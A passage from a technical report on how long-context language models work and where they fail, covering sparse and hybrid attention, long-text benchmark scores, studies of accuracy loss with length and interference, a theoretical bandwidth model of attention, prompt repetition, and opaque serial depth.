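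The full-attention layers store a compressed cache of 1,152 bytes per token and layer. If all 93 layers used this kind of attention, the cache for a million tokens would take 107 gigabytes. In the hybrid, where only 24 do, it takes 28 gigabytes. The hybrid can shrink the cache by a factor of at most 93/24, or 3.9, because the cache for those 24 layers still grows with the text. Those layers also make K3's attention computation grow with the square of the text's length.

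Both DeepSeek-V4 models alternate between two kinds of compressed layer. The selecting layer is described above. The heavily compressed layer merges every 128 tokens into a single entry and attends to all of these entries. Both kinds also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 selecting and 20 heavily compressed layers in V4-Flash, besides two layers that use only a sliding window. This table compares what different kinds of layer read for one token written after a million others.

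| Kind of layer | Index scores | What attention reads |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | none | 1,000,000 tokens |
| Sliding window of 128 | none | 128 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (if extended to this length) | 1,000,000 | 2,048 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selecting | 250,000 | 512 entries of 4 tokens, plus 128 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, heavily compressed | none | about 7,800 entries of 128 tokens, plus 128 tokens |
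| Kimi K3, linear | none | a table of 16,384 numbers per head |

At a million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at about 2% of what a common full-attention design would need. With V4-Pro's 61 layers, that design's cache would take 250 gigabytes, so V4-Pro's would take about 5 gigabytes.

Other developers have made similar choices. Z.ai's GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.2 use DeepSeek's sparse attention. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro mixes sliding-window layers with other layers and accepts a million tokens, according to the technology news site The Decoder. MiniMax credits a new attention mechanism for the million-token window of its M3, according to The Decoder's *MiniMax M3*.

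None of this seems to have hurt these models' performance on long texts much. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 74.7 on AA-LCR, against 74.3 for GPT-5.5, 73.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71.3 for GLM-5.2 and 70.0 for Claude Fable 5. On MRCR, a retrieval test, V4-Pro scored 83.5 at a million tokens, between Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. V4-Pro's accuracy was steady up to 128,000 tokens and fell after that.

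But these models differ in more than their attention, and the closed ones may also use forms that need less computation. Isolating the effect requires training the same model with full attention and with the alternative, which developers rarely do at full scale. Besides DeepSeek's test of V3.2, the main example is *Kimi Linear*, in which Zhang and colleagues report that their 48-billion-parameter hybrid beat full attention on short and long texts under matched conditions. Both results come from the companies that developed the methods. They make it unlikely that a well-built hybrid loses much on ordinary tests, though such tests may contain few questions that depend on forty scattered premises.

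### What no faster design can do

Alman and Yu (2024) proved in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* that some losses are unavoidable. (A transformer is a network built from attention layers.) They consider the task of finding the two most similar documents in a collection of *n*. Each document is described by a row of zeros and ones that records which key words from a list it contains.

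If the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do this in truly subquadratic time, meaning time proportional to *n*^1.99 or any other fixed power below 2. Yet a single full-attention unit, with a small network before it and another after it, can perform an equally hard task, deciding whether any pair is more similar than a given threshold. Unlike the theorems in the previous section, which were about computing attention, this one is about the task itself, so it applies to any design, including future ones.

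Models that use only sliding windows or only linear attention run in linear time, so the theorem rules them out for this task once *n* is large enough. It doesn't rule out DeepSeek's indexer or K3's hybrid, which still take quadratic time. The theorem also allows an eightfold reduction, because it restricts only how the time grows with *n*.

A model can spend more time on a problem by writing out intermediate steps, but the theorem applies to that time too, so a linear-time model would have to write close to *n*² tokens to compare *n* documents. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) shows that a network whose tokens attend only to a few fixed distances back, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, can carry out any computation if it writes enough steps and its context window is as long as the memory the computation needs. The proof constructs such networks but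 doesn't show whether training would find them.

### Windows of many millions of tokens

Some companies advertise much longer windows. In 2026 Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, launched a model with a 12-million-token window and announced one with a 50-million-token window. According to SoylentNews (2026), which reposted an article from The New Stack, the company says its attention selects relevant tokens without scoring all of them, so the computation grows only in proportion to length. Its chief technology officer, Alex Whedon, argues that hybrids offer just "a scalar benefit", which is true of K3's factor of 3.9.

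Subquadratic reports that its method is 7.2 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens and 52.2 times as fast at a million. If the method's running time grows linearly with the length of the text and full attention's grows quadratically, the speedup should grow about as fast as the length. The reported figures are consistent with this, since both increase between seven- and eightfold. But the company supplied the figures itself and hasn't released the weights, so outsiders can't check how the selection works. If the running time really is linear, Alman and Yu's theorem applies, and there are tasks the method must fail at.

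Its evidence that the model can use 12 million tokens is a score of 92.1% on a test of finding a planted passage in a long text. That score is impressive at such a length, but the test is close to the easiest use of a long window. Step 300 of the wide argument needs forty constraints. If a model found each one at that rate, and the misses were independent, it would find all forty about 4% of the time.

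## How well models use what is in a long text

The best models now rarely miss a passage planted in a long text. But a model can find every relevant passage and still reason worse than it would on a short text, and tests that only check whether it finds the passages don't show this.

### Finding one item among lookalikes

The first models with long context windows often failed to use information in the text they were given. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models did best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the text and worst when it was near the middle. RULER, a set of 13 tests that Nvidia published in 2024, also measures how well models collect several items from a text or reason about them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores, puts GPT-4 at 81.2% on RULER with texts of 128,000 tokens. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Jamba-1.5-large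 stayed above 90% at that length.

Developers now mostly use a harder test, OpenAI's MRCR v2 (short for multi-round coreference resolution). In a long artificial conversation, a user repeatedly asks for pieces of writing. In the hardest version, eight of the requests look the same. At the end, the model has to reproduce one particular answer, such as "the 2nd poem about tapirs" (an example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*). Because all the similar poems are about tapirs, the model also has to get their order right.

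The table shows scores on the eight-item version for three OpenAI models. The figures for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, come from the survey, and the figures for the other two come from OpenAI.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so its errors on longer texts came from the length rather than the task. Six months later, Astra did about as well on the longest texts as GPT-5.4 did on short ones. If Astra finds each constraint 96.3% of the time, the earlier calculation for the wide argument gives it a 22% chance of finding all forty in a million tokens. In texts half as long, it should have little difficulty finding them all.

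Scores from different testers are hard to compare. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists three scores for GPT-5.2 at around 256,000 tokens, ranging from 63.9% to 77.0%. The testers allowed different amounts of reasoning and averaged the scores differently. At a million tokens, it lists 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while DeepSeek reported 92.9 and 76.3 for the same models. The number of lookalike items may explain some of these gaps. Google has often quoted 91.5% for Gemini at 128,000 tokens, but its technical report gives Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 58.0% with eight such items.

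### Length lowers accuracy even when a model finds everything

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a model that finds the right passage in a long text uses it as well as it would in a short one. They split short problems into the question and the evidence, which contains everything needed for the answer. They put the evidence at the very beginning, the question at the very end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between.

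Most of the problems came from the standard tests GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and HumanEval (short programs). Du and colleagues added a task in which the model gets the values of 50 variables and must add up three of them. Separately, they told the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation from the original as a failure.

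Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens with essays as filler, about as many as it recited without filler. But its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have been distracting the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell by at least 7% on every task. They then masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. Here are the accuracies without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens, for Llama and for Mistral 7B, another small open model.

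| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

In the masked condition the network worked with the same words as in the short version, and the only difference was that the question was 30,000 positions further from the evidence. Du and colleagues link the drop in accuracy to the uneven training on positions described earlier. Accuracy also fell when the evidence was right next to the question and the blank spaces came before both, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

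Both are small models from 2024, and the larger commercial models of the time lost much less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got the sum of three variables right every time, even with 30,000 spaces added. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. Du and colleagues didn't measure recitation in the commercial models, so GPT-4o's loss could be partly a failure to find the evidence.

A simple remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant passages and then solve the problem from the copy alone, in a new, much shorter prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original text, this raised Mistral's score on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER. The method works only if the copy contains everything the answer depends on, and in a long argument the model may not be able to identify all of this until it has solved the problem.

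### Irrelevant text shortens a model's reasoning

Irrelevant text also shortens the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer, reasoning that might be expected to make up for such losses. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found this in *Reasoning Shift*, where they gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems from the IMOAnswerBench collection, first on their own and then after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

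| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

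The largest reduction was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on graduate-level science questions that came second in a conversation, after an unrelated problem, and its accuracy there fell by less than one point. On the same science questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6% after the Shakespeare extract. Rodionov and colleagues sorted a sample of the mathematics problems by difficulty and found the losses mainly among the medium and hard ones.

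The missing reasoning is mostly checking. In an analysis of the model Qwen3-32B, the reasoning up to the first candidate answer was only 12% shorter than usual, but the reasoning after it was 36% shorter. The model showed no sign of misunderstanding the task. Its reasoning included at most a brief remark that the Shakespeare was irrelevant.

In a further experiment, Rodionov and colleagues separated the effect of the surrounding text from that of the reasoning itself. They took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones. When only the problem came before the reasoning, the model ended its reasoning 21% of the time. When 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem, it did so 46% of the time, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" became much rarer. The model also rated its confidence higher with the irrelevant text, even though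 the partial solutions were identical.

Forcing the model to check its work helps, but less than removing the text. When the researchers inserted a sentence telling Gemma to check everything again, its accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they also removed the Shakespeare extract, it reached 71.8%, close to its score on the problems alone. Asking gpt-oss-120b for maximum effort made it write about 14% more both with and without the extract, so the extract still halved the length of its reasoning.

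Training can restore the length of a model's reasoning without restoring all of its accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples padded with irrelevant material. Afterwards, adding 32,000 tokens of padding to a set of competition problems barely shortened its reasoning but lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%. Before the training, the padding had lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 91.4%. Shorter reasoning therefore seems to cause only part of the loss, which fits what Du and colleagues found.

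None of these models is close to the frontier of December 2026, and Gemini 3 Flash, which started with the highest accuracy, lost the least on the mathematics problems. Still, the experiments resemble what happens in a long argument, since each step of the narrow argument is a small problem that depends on three lines and sits among thousands of irrelevant tokens.

### Combining many parts of a text

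The last step of the wide argument instead draws on the whole text. GraphWalks, another long-text test, comes closer to testing this. It fills the context window with a description of a network of points joined by one-way links. One task is to list a point's parents, which are all the points that link directly to it. The other is a breadth-first search, which follows the links from one point to the next points, then the links from those, and so on for several rounds.

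Both tasks use links from anywhere in the text, but they differ in depth. A model can find the parents by checking each link on its own, in any order. In the search, it can't tell which links matter in the second round until it has the results of the first.

Models have scored higher on parents than on the search. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.1% on parents and about 40% on the search in early 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*. Claude Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, scored 97.5 on parents and 79.4 on the search, according to Agentpedia, which takes the figures from Anthropic's June system card (the report that accompanies a new model). These are F1 scores, which fall when a list misses points or includes wrong ones. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread lists scores on the same search of 74.3 for the earlier Claude Mythos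 Preview and 68.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Mythos 5 can evidently gather scattered links almost without error, even at a million tokens, but it does noticeably worse on searches in which each round depends on the last. Its search score was 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 12 points lower at a million. The longer text also describes more of the network, so part of the drop may come from the bigger task rather than the greater length.

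More recent scores are harder to interpret. In its section on long texts, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports ProgramBench instead of GraphWalks or MRCR. In ProgramBench, a model receives a finished program and its documentation, but not the code, and has to write code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small utilities to the database system SQLite, and some runs fill the million-token window. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, against 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Opus 5. These tasks are much more like real work than working through a list of links, but the score also depends on programming skill. Without a short version of the same tasks for comparison, nobody can tell how many of the failures came from length.

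### When old values interfere with new ones

Long arguments also contain statements that are later revised, as when an author tightens a bound or corrects a lemma but leaves the old version in the text. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured how well models keep to the latest version. They adapted a method from psychology for studying proactive interference, in which something a person learned earlier makes it harder to recall something newer.

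Their test gives the model a stream of entries, each with a key and a value. Each key is a category, such as "visual art" or "tools", and each value is a word from that category. The value of "visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat and finally seascape, with entries for other keys mixed in at random. At the end, the model has to give the last value of every key. The main experiment used 46 keys, and each received between 3 and 400 values. With 400 values per key, the stream has 18,400 entries, of which 18,354 are out of date.

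Accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. A model that went from 100% to zero between 3 and 400 updates, which is about seven doublings, would lose about 14 points per doubling. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 updates. Models in the next size group also started with perfect scores, but all except one fell to zero.

When there were few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. With more updates, they came from further back, and eventually many were words that had never appeared in the stream. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in a fixed order instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates, which was higher for larger models, and then collapsed.

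The attention formula suggests one reason for the logarithm, although Wang and Sun didn't test it. Every old entry for a key resembles the current one and so takes some of the attention weight. To get as much weight as the old entries combined, the current entry must score higher than they do by the natural logarithm of their number, which is 0.7 for two old entries and 6.0 for 399.

More updates also make the text longer, which could have lowered accuracy by itself. To rule this out, Wang and Sun kept the stream at 46 keys, with either 125 or 350 updates each, and varied only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when asked for two keys, but less than 5% right when asked for all 46. Accuracy fell almost as it did when the stream grew with the number of keys. The length of the input therefore can't explain the decline, though the length of the answer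 might have contributed, since reporting more values takes more text.

Longer values had an even stronger effect. With 20 updates per key, lengthening each value from one word to ten pushed every model below 40%.

In Wang and Sun's comparison of 30 open models, the number of parameters predicted a model's score (p = 0.005), but the length of its context window didn't (p = 0.886). The score was the area under the model's accuracy curve. Together, parameter count and window length explained only 26% of the variation in scores. Mixture-of-experts models did no better than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters, and often did worse, perhaps because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

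Wang and Sun inserted instructions to disregard all earlier values of a key, but this hardly helped. The instructions changed accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates and made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them. It worked much better to insert a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant gave made-up ones, and the user announced a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. But the fake exchange weakens the influence of everything before it, including anything the model may still need.

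Written reasoning also didn't help in three of four comparisons between the reasoning and ordinary versions of a model. The reasoning versions reached their output limit at about 100 updates or fewer.

People seem to cope with interference differently. In the psychology experiments that Wang and Sun cite, earlier items at first make the latest one harder to recall, but beyond a certain point adding more does little further harm. One explanation is that people detach an old item from its cue before they store the new one. They also recall better when told to forget the old items. The models' accuracy did not level off in this way. Because the evidence about people comes from separate experiments, it is more useful for comparing how recall changes as items are added than for judging whether people or models would do better on 18,400 entries.

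An ordinary network can't detach anything in this way, because every old key and value stays in its cache. The linear layers of Kimi K3, however, correct what they return for a key when it repeats, so hybrid designs may be less prone to interference.

Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, and MRCR gives some indication of how models have changed since. It also partly tests interference, because seven lookalikes compete with the right answer. GPT-6 Astra's scores show that a model can now handle that many competitors almost perfectly in texts of up to a million tokens. But Wang and Sun's hardest condition had far more competitors, 399 for each key, and the model had to report 46 keys at once.

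## How much information a model can combine in one step

In a retrieval test such as MRCR, the answer is in one place, and a language model only has to find it. Other questions, such as whether the warehouse ledger has more ins than outs, depend on information spread across the text. Schnabel and colleagues proved their result about the ledger question in a mathematical model of how much information can be combined in one step. They call it the bounded attention prefix oracle. This report calls it the bandwidth model because it limits the flow of information from earlier text to later text.

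### Two ways across a cut

The network computes its answer at the last token, so wherever a text is divided in two, any information the answer needs from the first part must reach the second.

One way to carry information from the earlier part of the input to the later part is in a summary, such as a running count, which the network has to compute before it reaches the later part. In the bandwidth model, this summary can hold at most *a* bits.

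The other way is attention, which can take the later part into account. If the question at the end is about line 1,312, attention can go straight to that line. The bandwidth model lets *b* tokens across in this way, and attention has to judge each token separately, by its value and position. In symbols,

answer = *h*(*f*(earlier part), *G*, later part, *k*),

where *k* is the position of the cut, *f* produces the summary of *a* bits, *G* is the set of at most *b* tokens, and *h* combines everything into an answer. The answer has to be right for every input and every cut. If attention would pick more than *b* tokens, the answer has to be right whichever *b* of them get across.

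The functions *f* and *h* can be anything, however long they would take to compute, so the bandwidth model can fail at a problem only because information is missing.

A problem is easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and hard if *a* or *b* has to grow with the input. Even hard problems can be solved, since a summary as long as the earlier text is always enough.

### Easy problems and hard ones

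One example is a list of 200 numbers followed by a request for item 57. If the cut comes after item 120, the model can use attention to fetch item 57, which is one token. If the cut comes after item 40, item 57 is already in the later part, so nothing has to be carried across the cut. The problem therefore needs no summary and one token of attention, which Schnabel and colleagues write as (0, 1). A summary alone would have to contain the whole list, because any item might be requested.

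The reverse is true of the ledger, where a summary needs only one bit to track whether the number of ins is odd, but has to contain the count itself to tell whether there are more ins than outs. The count takes 11 bits for 2,000 lines, and its size grows with the logarithm of the ledger's length. Attention barely helps, because no single line is enough to tell whether ins outnumber outs. Schnabel and colleagues proved that the summary still needs about log *n* bits even if *b* grows almost as fast as the list.

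| Problem | What has to cross the cut | Class |
|---|---|---|
| What is item *i* of the list? | 1 token | easy |
| Is the number of ones odd? | 1 bit | easy |
| Are two lists of ones and zeros identical? | 1 bit and 1 token | easy |
| Does any number in the list add up to zero with the last one? | 1 token | easy |
| Are there more ones than zeros? | about log₂ *n* bits | hard |
| Do any two numbers in the list add up to zero with the last one? | a summary that grows in proportion to *n*/*b* | hard |
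| Does a path lead from one point of a network to another? | *a* or *b* growing at least as fast as the cube root of the number of links | hard |

Comparing two lists involves every entry but is easy, because a single mismatch proves that they differ, and attention can search for one. Step 300 of the wide argument is harder because it has forty constraints, none of which settles anything alone. If the summary contained nothing useful, attention would have to retrieve all forty.

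### Does the conclusion follow?

The last problem in the table, reachability, matters most for arguments. The input lists the links of a network in any order, each leading from one point to another, and ends with two points. If each link stands for an implication, such as "if A then B", a path from the first point to the second means that the second statement follows from the first. Real arguments also contain steps that need several premises together. Deciding what follows in such arguments is at least as hard, because arguments with only single-premise steps are a special case.

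Checking an argument already written out in order is a much smaller task than reachability, the problem a reader faces when the implications are scattered through a text. Each step of the narrow argument depends on at most three earlier lines.

The proof that reachability is hard builds two networks that the bandwidth model can't tell apart. Suppose a 6-bit summary and 3 tokens of attention were enough for every network. The proof starts with five separate paths, each with 76 links and its own starting point and end point. The text is cut after the list of links, so the later part contains only the question.

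There are 25 possible questions, one for each pair of a start and an end. For each question, we permanently fix three links that attention would select, or all of them if it would select fewer than three. This gives at most 75 decoys. Every network we build contains them, so attention may select the same links every time. Each path has 76 stages, so at least one stage has no decoys.

At that stage, we can join the five paths in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, each giving a different network. A 6-bit summary can take only 64 values, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two of the networks must have the same summary.

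At least one starting point leads to different ends in those two networks, say A in the first and B in the second. If the question is whether it leads to A, the right answer is yes for the first network and no for the second. But the summary, the links from attention and the question are the same in both cases, so the model gives the same answer, which must be wrong for one of the networks.

For any fixed values of *a* and *b*, there is some network for which they are too small. A larger *a* means that network must have more paths, and a larger *b* means the paths must be longer. Schnabel and colleagues suspect that the real requirement grows faster than the rate they proved.

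Real networks have many layers of attention, so a later layer can use what an earlier one retrieved. Schnabel and colleagues extended the proof to any fixed number of attention layers with scores that rank the tokens, and showed that reachability, majority and the three-number problem all stay hard. The extra layers do make some other tasks possible, such as repeatedly finding the last place where a word occurred and reading the word after it.

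### Experiments without written reasoning

Schnabel and colleagues tested whether real models fail on the same problems as the bandwidth model. They used a larger and a smaller version each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, and the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. Each problem had 100 examples at each of four sizes, from 6 to 200. On the yes-or-no problems, guessing would be right half the time.

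The researchers tried to design tests that models couldn't solve with shortcuts. In the reachability test, the network consisted of two separate paths of equal length, and the two points were either on the same path or on different ones. In the majority test, the numbers of ones and zeros differed by one.

Most models did well at every input length on looking up an item, comparing two lists, and finding a number that cancels the last one. On reachability, majority and the three-number problem, accuracy was either low even on the shortest inputs or fell quickly as length increased. At length 200, no model did better than guessing on any of these three. Larger versions of the models did better overall, but their accuracy also fell with length.

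Two further problems fitted the pattern less well: finding the only number that occurs once in a list, and finding a member of one set that is missing from another. Both are hard in a different sense, because the information they need grows with the number of different tokens that could appear. Accuracy also fell on these problems, but by less. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that lengthening the list was only a rough way to make them harder.

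The same pattern appeared in three more realistic tasks. In the first, a model received a set of hotel reviews and had to find the only negative one, which is close to a lookup. In the second, it had to say whether most of the reviews were positive, which requires a count. In the third, it received a short Python program with two chains of assignments, with lines such as `x0 = x6` and `x3 = x0`, and had to say whether a certain variable ended up with the value "a". This is another form of reachability. Models were far more reliable at finding the negative review than at either of the other tasks. The researchers had first used another model to check that each review was clearly positive or negative, so the difficulty was in combining the reviews rather than understanding them.

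All of these models date from 2024, but Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, repeated the test on GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. They switched its reasoning off and gave it 500 examples of each hard problem at each of six sizes, from 5 to 101. As the problems got larger, accuracy soon fell to chance on all three hard problems, but it was nearly perfect on two easy ones, finding the largest number in a list and comparing two lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy also fell to chance on the hard problems with the smallest reasoning allowance Google permits. They left Claude out because Anthropic's interface offered no way to turn its reasoning off completely.

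With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 also solved nearly all of the hard examples, which is consistent with a theorem that written steps remove the limit. GPT-5.2 can evidently interpret these problems and apply a method that solves them, and it fails only when it has to produce the answer in one step.

### Is bandwidth really the cause?

Nobody has measured *a* or *b* inside a commercial model. Schnabel and colleagues inferred the limit from the problems that models get wrong, and they say they don't know what causes it.

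The amounts of information involved make the theory hard to take literally. An 8-bit summary can hold any count up to 255, which is enough for the longest lists in the majority test. If too small a summary fully explained GPT-4o's errors on that test, the model could pass on fewer than 8 usable bits, which is less than it takes to specify one ordinary token. Yet the network has thousands of numbers for every token in every layer. The experiments support the ranking of problems into easy and hard much better than they support any particular value of *a*.

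A transformer can also solve the majority problem in principle. If each "in" has the value +1 and each "out" has the value −1, attention that weights every line equally outputs their average, which is positive exactly when there are more ins than outs. The bandwidth model rules this out because the average draws on every token at once. Schnabel and colleagues reply that a network may be able to represent a solution that training never finds. They also suggest that low bandwidth could be useful if it helps a network generalise from the language it was trained on.

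The averaging method also becomes more sensitive to error as the list grows. When ins lead by one, the average is about 0.005 in a list of 201 and 0.0005 in a list of 2,001, which small errors elsewhere in the network could easily outweigh. There is some evidence that attention gets less precise as a task demands more. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) used the N-back test from psychology, in which each item is compared with the one *N* places earlier. As *N* increased, attention was spread more thinly over the tokens, which may explain why performance has a limit. But this is a correlation, and the task is much simpler than finding a majority.

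*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys two other explanations alongside bandwidth. One is depth, the limit set by the number of layers, which could well contribute to the failures on reachability. In the largest networks that Tomlinson and colleagues used, which had 101 points with about three links each, a typical route has four or five links. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has found that recent models can chain two or three facts without written reasoning, so four or five may be near the limit. But depth can't explain the failures on majority, because a single layer of averaging is enough for that task.

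The other explanation is that majority questions require exactness, which may add to the difficulty of counting but is not enough to make a problem difficult. Neural networks learn smooth functions most naturally, while the answer to a majority question can flip when a single entry changes. The numbers of ones and zeros in the tests always differed by one, so every example was one change away from the opposite answer. But comparing two lists is also sensitive to small changes. Schnabel and colleagues created the unequal lists by swapping just two entries, and most models still noticed the difference.

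A better test would use a problem on which the explanations disagree, such as telling whether a list has an odd number of ones. This problem is easy in the bandwidth model, but it is as sharp as a problem can be, because changing any entry changes the answer. Schnabel and colleagues themselves cite research showing that transformers have trouble learning a method for it that works on longer lists, but neither set of experiments includes it. Even if a model failed at this problem, that would not refute the theory, under which models can fail at easy problems for other reasons. Only a model that solved a hard problem in one step, at ever greater lengths, would refute the theory.

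### Giving the model the text twice

The summary in the bandwidth model is weak partly because the network has to make it before the question arrives. If that matters in practice, repeating the whole prompt should help, because the network then processes the second copy with the question already available.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven commercial models that answered without reasoning. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly lowered it. In multiple-choice tests, it helped more when the options came before the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated text.

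The largest gain came on what should be the easiest task, giving the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21.33% of the time with one copy of the list and 97.33% with two. The theory classes this as a (0, 1) problem by assuming that attention has access to every token's exact position. Schnabel and colleagues printed a number beside each item in their own lookup test, which removed the need for exact positions. Lookup accuracy therefore depends on how the text labels its parts, and an argument with numbered steps should be easier to use than one without.

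Repeating the prompt doubles the cache and quadruples the attention computation for reading it, which is a problem for long texts. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated only the tokens that were hardest to predict from their context. This kept most of the benefit with 59.4% of the cache and 79.0% of the prompt-reading computation that full repetition needs.

With a second copy of the input, the original bandwidth model could solve every problem. Tomlinson and colleagues noticed that wherever the doubled input is cut, one side contains a complete copy. Since the theory puts no limit on computation, that side can work out the answer and pass it on in a single bit. They closed this loophole by requiring that the summary be something the bandwidth model can compute. Majority and reachability remain hard under the new rule, and doubling the input no longer gets around the limit.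 Repetition should therefore help little with long examples of either problem, but Leviathan and colleagues didn't test them.

Newer models seem to benefit from extra tokens even when the tokens contain no information. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition math problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the problem was followed by filler, such as a row of numbers, and by the same amount when the prompt repeated the problem many times. Filler can't carry missing information across a cut, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers. A single step in these models is therefore limited at least partly by the amount of computation rather than by the flow of information.

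## How far a model can reason without writing steps down

Filler tokens give a network more positions at which to compute but no more layers, so they don't let it compute a longer chain of results in which each depends on the one before. If a network with 80 layers could derive one statement of the narrow argument per layer, it would derive at most 80 of the 300 statements in a single pass. To continue, it would have to write down the 80th and start again from the bottom layer.

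Real layers don't correspond exactly to the steps of an argument, because one layer performs many operations in sequence and what counts as a layer varies between designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count operations instead of layers, using a measure they call opaque serial depth.

### Opaque serial depth

The measure starts from a circuit, which is a network of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output, so operations that can happen at the same time don't add to each other's depth. Adding eight numbers has a depth of 3, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. In general, adding *n* numbers has a depth of log₂*n*, rounded up.

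The depth of a neural network is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. The size limit excludes a giant table that lists the answer to every possible input. Opaque serial depth is the depth of the longest stretch of computation between points that people can read. In an ordinary language model the tokens are readable, so the longest such stretch is a single pass through the model.

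Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the products. The units in the four-unit layers then replace negative results with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (one input, so nothing to add) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
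| Second layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. For large networks nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit, but the network's own operations already form a circuit, and its depth is an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the bound is

11,322 + 20 · log₂*T*,

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. That gives 11,522 for 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for 131,072, the longest text the model accepts. Making the text 128 times longer adds only about 1%. The logarithm comes from attention, which adds up contributions from every token, so doubling the text adds one round to each of these sums.

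Most of these operations are single additions and multiplications, far smaller than a step in an argument. The smallest model in the family, Gemma 3 1B, has a bound of 4,490 operations across 26 layers, or about 170 per layer. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to derive one statement from another, and training may leave much of the available depth unused.

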